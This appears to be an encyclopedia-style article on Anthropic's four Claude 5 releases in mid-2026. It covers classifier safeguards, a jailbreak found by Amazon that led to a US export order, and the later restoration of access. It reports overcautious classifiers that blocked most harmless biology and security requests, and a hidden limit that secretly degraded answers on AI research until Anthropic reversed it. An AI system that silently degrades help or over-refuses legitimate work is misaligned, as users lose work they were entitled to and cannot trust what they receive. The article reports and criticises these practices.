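# Anthropic's four Claude 5 releases, June to July 2026

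## Anthropic's models before June 2026, and the four releases in brief

Claude is a family of large language models that the San Francisco company Anthropic develops and sells. People use the models to answer questions and write text and code, and increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In June and July 2026, Anthropic released four models under the Claude 5 name. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 came out together on 9 June. They are two configurations of the same underlying model, with different safeguards and customers. Claude Sonnet 5 followed three weeks later, and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

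| Model | Release date | Who could use it | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Vetted partners, at first only those in Project Glasswing | Same model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The general public | Same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | The general public; default model on the Free and Pro plans | Its own model, successor to Sonnet 4.6 |
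| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Paying customers; default model on the Max plan | Its own model, successor to Opus 4.8 |

Customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, after a US government directive, and got it back around the end of the month.

The count of four treats Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as separate releases, although the same model is behind both. Anthropic's *Release notes*, its dated log for customers, has only three launch entries for the period, because the 9 June entry covers Fable 5 and leaves Mythos 5 to a linked announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* counted each name and called Opus 5 the fourth Claude 5 release in less than two months. According to Anthropic, only the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was more capable overall than anything it had trained before.

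News reports disagree about two of the dates, including Opus 5's release date. Axios and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, an article for The Next Web, both wrote that Anthropic was releasing the model on a Thursday. But The Next Web's article is timestamped 24 July 2026, which was a Friday. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026), published the same day, says the model came out "today", and Anthropic's release notes and system card also give 24 July, so the date is not in much doubt. Perhaps Anthropic had planned a Thursday launch and the wording survived a delay, but that is a guess.

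Anthropic's own records give 30 June as the release date of Sonnet 5. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) appeared that day, and the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the same day that the model "came out this morning" (*What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). The date is sometimes confused with 1 July, when some of the coverage appeared. Quartz's report has 1 July in its web address, but its text puts the launch on Tuesday, which was 30 June.

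### Tiers and token prices

Anthropic names each model by a tier and a number. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest tier and was not part of the summer's releases. Sonnet is between Haiku and Opus. Thurrott's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 5* reports Anthropic's advice to use Sonnet, which is faster and cheaper, for most day-to-day work and Opus for complex work with many steps. Opus was the top tier until April 2026, when Anthropic introduced what it calls Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines the new tier only as more capable than Opus. Fable 5 is also in this tier, but has a different name because its safeguards differ from those of Mythos 5.

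A higher version number does not necessarily mean a more capable model across tiers. Sonnet 5 has a higher number than Opus 4.8 and came out a month later, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, it trails the Opus and Mythos-class models in almost all cases. The gap between tiers also varies. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is close to Fable 5 in general ability, and ahead of it on some tests, at half the price.

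Developers who build Claude into their own software pay by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. Anthropic charges one price per million tokens for input, which is everything the model reads, and a higher price for output, which is everything it writes. Opus 4.8 costs $5 for input and $25 for output. If a developer gives it 100,000 tokens of contracts and gets back a 10,000-token analysis, the input costs 50 cents and the output 25 cents, for a total of 75 cents. The same token counts would cost $1.50 on Fable 5, at $10 and $50, and $3.75 on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, at $25 and $125.

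List prices are only a rough guide to what a task costs. Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5* lists a 50% discount for work submitted in batches, and a price of $1 instead of $10 per million tokens for input that the system has already stored. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so one with a higher price per token can still cost less per task. Customers can change how many tokens a model uses through an effort setting, which controls how much computation it does. Per-token prices mostly don't affect subscribers to plans such as Pro and Max, who pay a flat fee and work within usage limits.

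### System cards, Risk Reports and the policy behind them

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, reporting its tests of the model's capabilities and safety. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), because they have the same trained parameters. The card is more than 300 pages long. Anthropic revised it on 11 June and again on 25 June, when it corrected the summary's rating of one kind of risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body.

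Anthropic runs many of the tests in a card on versions of the model other than the one customers get. During training it saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and runs some tests on those. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. For Mythos 5, the human trials on biological weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the finished model, though it expected the two to have broadly similar capabilities in this area. Unless a card notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot.

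The tests that matter most for catastrophic risk follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules that Anthropic wrote for itself and first published in September 2023. (A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, deals with legal obligations in California and the European Union.) The RSP sets out dangerous capabilities and commits the company to test its models for them. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons:

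- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop new ones.

Another threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research teams. The policy also covers alignment risk, the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting in ways its developer did not intend.

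Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the company's plainest account of how its documents fit together. A system card covers one new model and how it changes the last overall assessment of risk. That assessment, the Risk Report, covers all of the company's models, the threats they might pose and the protections in place. Risk Reports come out on their own schedule, so a new model can arrive without one. If the new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it does not advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. That allowance is directly relevant to how much testing Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 received.

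A later Risk Report can also supersede the cards' conclusions. All three cards from June and July rated alignment risk as very low. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate to low, explaining on its Transparency Hub that recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain (Anthropic, 2026).

All of this is Anthropic's reporting on its own products. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, considers Risk Reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 29 April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request external review of the reports, according to Anthropic's policy page. The policy changed again during the releases. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against version 3.3, and *Responsible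 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, between the releases of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Before June 2026, most of Anthropic's customers could not use its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) first reported the model's existence in March, after a data leak, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. It is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at hacking to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

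According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

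Outsiders can check these three examples because the maintainers have patched the flaws. At the time, only Anthropic's own statement supported the total of "thousands". For many of the unpatched flaws, the company published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others confirm later that it had the details on the day it made the claim.

The model could help attackers as well as defenders find software flaws, and Anthropic decided against a general release. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave the size of the jump in capabilities as its reason. It instead offered the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits,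 after which participants would pay the $25 and $125 rates.

Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it said in the same April announcement that it eventually wanted all its users to be able to use Mythos-class models safely. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, and it planned to test new ones on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

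### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept upgrading the models that anyone could buy. The dates below come from its release notes, except the Mythos Preview date, which appears only in the Glasswing announcement.

| Date | Model | Access | Days since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | General | 40 (after Haiku 4.5) |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | General | 73 |
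| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | General | 12 |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Restricted | 49 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | General | 9 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | General | 42 |

Anthropic launched six models at uneven intervals over about six months, one of them restricted. Twice before the summer, it had already launched two models within a fortnight.

Customers would compare the Claude 5 releases with Opus 4.8. Quartz described it as an upgrade to Anthropic's most capable generally available model, with gains over Opus 4.7 in coding, reasoning and office work, at the same standard price. Customers could also pay for a fast mode that ran at about 2.5 times the normal speed. Opus 4.8 topped a leading intelligence ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On the day Opus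 4.8 came out, it still lagged behind Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected to release Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a little over a week before the June launch.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The roughly 50 initial partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and patching them. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It said it was working as fast as it could towards a general release of its own, but it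 had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards this would require and knew of no other developer that had.

Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that it now called robust enough. The two statements seem inconsistent. Part of the explanation may be that on 2 June Anthropic was asking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, while at the launch it conceded that Fable 5's were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

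## 9 June: one model released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model but differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and can stop the model from responding. Fable 5 runs with all of the classifiers, while Anthropic switches some of them off in Mythos 5, which it provides to customers it has vetted.

On launch day, everyone who already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity classifiers off. Anthropic's launch announcement also promised a programme for a small number of biology researchers, who would get the model with the biology and chemistry classifiers off but the cybersecurity classifiers on. One paragraph of the announcement calls that version Fable 5 and another calls it Mythos 5, so the names don't reliably indicate what a customer can do with the model. Under a new condition for both,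 Anthropic would keep all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. It said it would not train models on the data.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5's new classifiers cover four subjects:

- Cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting software flaws and other steps in an attack, such as moving from one machine to the next. Much of this is also everyday work for people who defend computer systems.
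- Biology and chemistry. At launch the classifiers caught most requests in these fields. Anthropic's recent models already had narrower filters against bioweapons.
- Distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers.
- Frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic did not intend this classifier to affect most AI research.

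Anthropic has described the process in most detail for cybersecurity. Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, checks this exchange, as it does every other. If the probe flags it as suspicious, the exchange goes to a second language model trained to recognise harmful cyber work. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange.

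The next step depends on the product. In the web, desktop and phone apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and a notice identifies it to the user. A developer who uses Fable 5 through the programming interface (API) gets only a refusal by default, with a code for the category. The developer can have their own software send the request to another model, or opt in to an automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switches to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the tool records the switch in a separate log, not in the answer.

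A block can come well into a task. ExploitBench tests whether models can build attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on it, but after an average of 27 turns. A single answer or piece of software from a long task can therefore come partly from Fable 5 and partly from Opus 4.8.

### Results against Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview

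The scores below, all percentages, come from Anthropic's system card. A dash means that the card gives no score.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing faults in real software | 69.2 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 80 |
| FrontierCode, hardest set | Code changes of production quality | 13.4 | – | – | 29.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 82.7 | – | 88.0 | 84.3 |
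| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Very hard questions from many fields | 49.8 | 56.8 | 59.0 | – |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | Biology research problems | 40 | 29.6 | 46.1 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 83.4 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Firefox 147 | Writing working attacks on browser flaws | 8.8 | 70.8 | 88.4 | – |

For the general public, Fable 5 was a large improvement over Opus 4.8. It scored about 11 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and more than twice as high on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, which the company Cognition built from real changes to open-source projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7% on those tasks.

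Project Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos Preview since April, gained much less. Mythos 5 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro and very slightly lower on OSWorld. It improved more at writing browser attacks and on the hard biology problems, but Anthropic told these customers to expect something comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. The public's gain on 9 June was therefore mostly access to a level of capability that a small group had already had for two months.

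Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 also depends on how often the classifiers fire. Anthropic did not report cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Even on Terminal-Bench, a general test of coding and command-line work, the classifiers sent 20.9% of Fable 5's trials to Opus 4.8, which finished them. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points without safeguards but by only 1.6 points with them. The diverted trials seem to have removed about two-thirds of the lead, though some of that may be chance.

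Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, also ranked Fable 5 first, but by a smaller margin. It evaluated the model before release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's index of ten tests, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and 3.5 ahead of Opus 4.8. The Decoder described this as twice the price for 5.7% more performance. The percentage is correct for the index scores, but the index doesn't measure how much work a model can do. On FrontierCode, the same two models' scores differ by a factor of more than two. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

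The announcement's most striking examples come from Anthropic and its customers. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job it estimated would have taken a whole team more than two months. Anthropic's protein designers said that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. When Fable 5 customers asked biology questions, most of those questions went to Opus 4.8 instead.

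### What it cost to use

At $10 and $50, Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, argued that customers would still see a "lower overall cost per task", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Her claim is plausible for difficult coding. On FrontierCode, Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort, so a customer could lower the effort setting and still get a better result. The claim was not true on Humanity's Last Exam, where a full run cost Artificial Analysis about $2,200, more than for any other model it had tested. The Decoder pointed out that requests rerouted by the classifiers also count towards the bill.

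Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, though it used up their allowance twice as fast as Opus did. After that date they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to include it in subscriptions again. Anthropic said it preferred to give subscribers access sooner on these terms than to make them wait.

### Launching early with broad classifiers

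Anthropic made a similar choice about the safeguards. A classifier can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one, and it also has to withstand people who disguise what they are asking for. Improving all of this takes many rounds of training and testing. The system card says that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and that it would work on precision, which means blocking fewer harmless requests, after the launch.

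The company set the classifiers' boundary so that they would block many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. The margin was widest in biology, where the classifiers blocked almost everything.

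Penn said much the same in public, telling Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that Opus 4.8 could end up handling some legitimate scientific and security work. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her as saying that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a much more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. Releasing it earlier with broad classifiers is fairly defensible, because the downside fell mostly on customers with harmless questions, who got a weaker model's answer. This defense holds only if the classifiers also stopped dangerous requests, and the UK AI Security Institute was still working on ways around them on launch day.

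### The harmless requests that Fable 5 didn't answer

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely by kind of work. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 2% of office tasks and about 8% of tasks across the whole index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's, because test questions are harder and more scientific than most of what people ask a chatbot. But biologists who paid for Fable 5 were using Opus 4.8 for most of their professional work.

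Simple questions also set off the biology classifier. Anthropic later said there would be far fewer fallbacks for uses such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology in a classroom. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

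The fallbacks also made it hard for outsiders to measure how good Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected several cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered those that Fable 5 refused. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. The same change made a difference of only about 0.2 points on Vals AI's overall index. In Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, the classifiers intervened in about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known abstract reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because the 30-day retention rule would have left its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

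Anthropic had promised to narrow the classifiers soon. But first, at the end of June, it added a cybersecurity classifier as part of getting Fable 5 back on the market, and this flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The biology work took most of July. Anthropic sets out what the classifier should block and allow in written rules that it calls the classifier's constitution. It rewrote these rules to describe exemptions for harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still caught harmful requests and those that could serve good or bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on 7 August that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in the company's tests.

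If that figure is right, the great majority of biology requests that Fable 5 turned away at launch were ones Anthropic did not consider risky. Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in how often the classifiers fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that description, less can be inferred about the other requests Fable 5 turned away. Either way, the new classifier did little for professional scientists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

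Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity classifiers with the next model, Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let customers use the model to find software flaws, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier AI development, but at first Anthropic had the system make those answers worse without telling the user. The launch announcement described the cybersecurity, biology and distillation classifiers but did not mention this restriction. Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the system card, which said the intervention was "not visible to the user" and would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

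According to the revised system card, the first version of the restriction changed the model's own capabilities as it ran. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic called apparent distress in the model, though it found no increase in distress with the version it released. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that the model quietly rerouted requests to a lesser one and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction, but both claims seem wrong.

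Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could help other companies build equally dangerous AI systems without equivalent protections. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the ban.

Within hours of the launch, AI researchers, including safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic, were objecting on social media. Several of their complaints were about secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the practice "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Although the figure of 0.03% was low, the restriction was invisible, so anyone doing AI work who got a poor answer from Fable 5 would have paid for it without being able to tell whether the model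 had simply failed or Anthropic had interfered.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while undermining anyone else who tried. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and power to become more concentrated. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, expected it to hold back people who develop AI for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Neyshabur's worry may have been overstated, since Anthropic said it was targeting only work such as training infrastructure and chip design. But outsiders could hardly check what was restricted, because the system gave no sign when the restriction applied.

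Anthropic backed down within two days. It apologised, saying in a statement, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and revised the system card on 11 June. Under the new policy, the apps would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user every time, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. The API would return a reason for the refusal.

The company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was again about speed. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so using one had let Anthropic ship quickly while blocking very few harmless requests. It was more precise than the biology safeguard, which was also rushed, but it worked by misleading people, which is harder to defend than a crude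 safeguard that people can see.

Anthropic told Goldman that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. The change dealt only with the complaints about secrecy. Anthropic could still use its best model to develop the next one, while customers who wanted Fable 5 for the same kind of work would now get Opus 4.8 and a notice. Willison welcomed the new openness but thought it would be "a whole lot better" to drop this category of refusals entirely.

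## 12 to 30 June: Fable 5 is withdrawn and restored

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on the evening of 12 June to comply with a US government order. Fable 5 had been on the market for a little over three days. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, the day Anthropic released Sonnet 5, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

### From launch to shutdown

The trouble began in launch week, when Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable 5 to give help that its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to use Mythos Preview, told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged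 him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had that Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. By both accounts, Anthropic had a chance to withdraw the models before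 the formal order and did not take it.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

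### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report is not public, and most of the available detail comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's 30 June account, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier. If those tests are sound, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from other available models.

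Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic privately showed her the report. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had only done what software defenders need it to do.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than so many expert signatures would normally be, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

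### The legal power behind the order

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, of a kind that export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

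- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will be diverted to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

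Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. US export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered non-citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Bloomberg (2026), which saw the letter.

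Lawyers doubted that these powers reached so far. Fable 5's customers use the model on remote computers and never receive a copy, and the department's export bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the bureau already had that authority. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But Lawfare, writing before the legal basis was public, saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework".

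### Why the government acted

Fortune traced the order to Amazon's warning. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) instead reported the reason given in Lutnick's letter, which was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

These explanations are compatible. Amazon's finding explains why the government acted on 12 June when, according to a source close to Anthropic, it had not objected to the launch three days earlier. The department has to assert a risk of diversion before it can use section 744.22(b), so Lutnick would have needed to mention that risk whatever had prompted the letter. Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters had itself reported a day earlier, in *Amazon voiced concerns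 about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), that Jassy was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns.

Officials may still have feared diversion. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

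Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before the launch. The administration had approved the company's list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos Preview, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports named it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to impose controls they were already considering.

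Some critics suspected a political motive for the order. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Fable 5's hidden restriction that week, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery".

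Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, gave the official explanation to a House committee in July. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

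His account seems incomplete. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An evaluation alone would not explain why the government changed its mind within three days. Amazon's report most likely made an existing worry about who could use the technology urgent.

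### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but that round had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June, Lutnick made the first concession by allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The permission covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed unchanged. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) presents this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available, even with safeguards.

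Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in everyday programming.

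The new classifier blocks the behaviour in the report, which Anthropic itself described as routine defensive work that its original safeguards would have blocked only out of caution. In a post after the relaunch, Anthropic wrote that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. The new classifier therefore seems to have done more to satisfy the government than to remove a danger. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse at defence, and the extra false alarms suggest she was at least partly right.

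Anthropic also made promises about how it would deal with the government in future:

- Designated officials would get early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- The company would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would assign staff and computing capacity to joint research.

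Anthropic also began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.

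### A scale for rating jailbreaks

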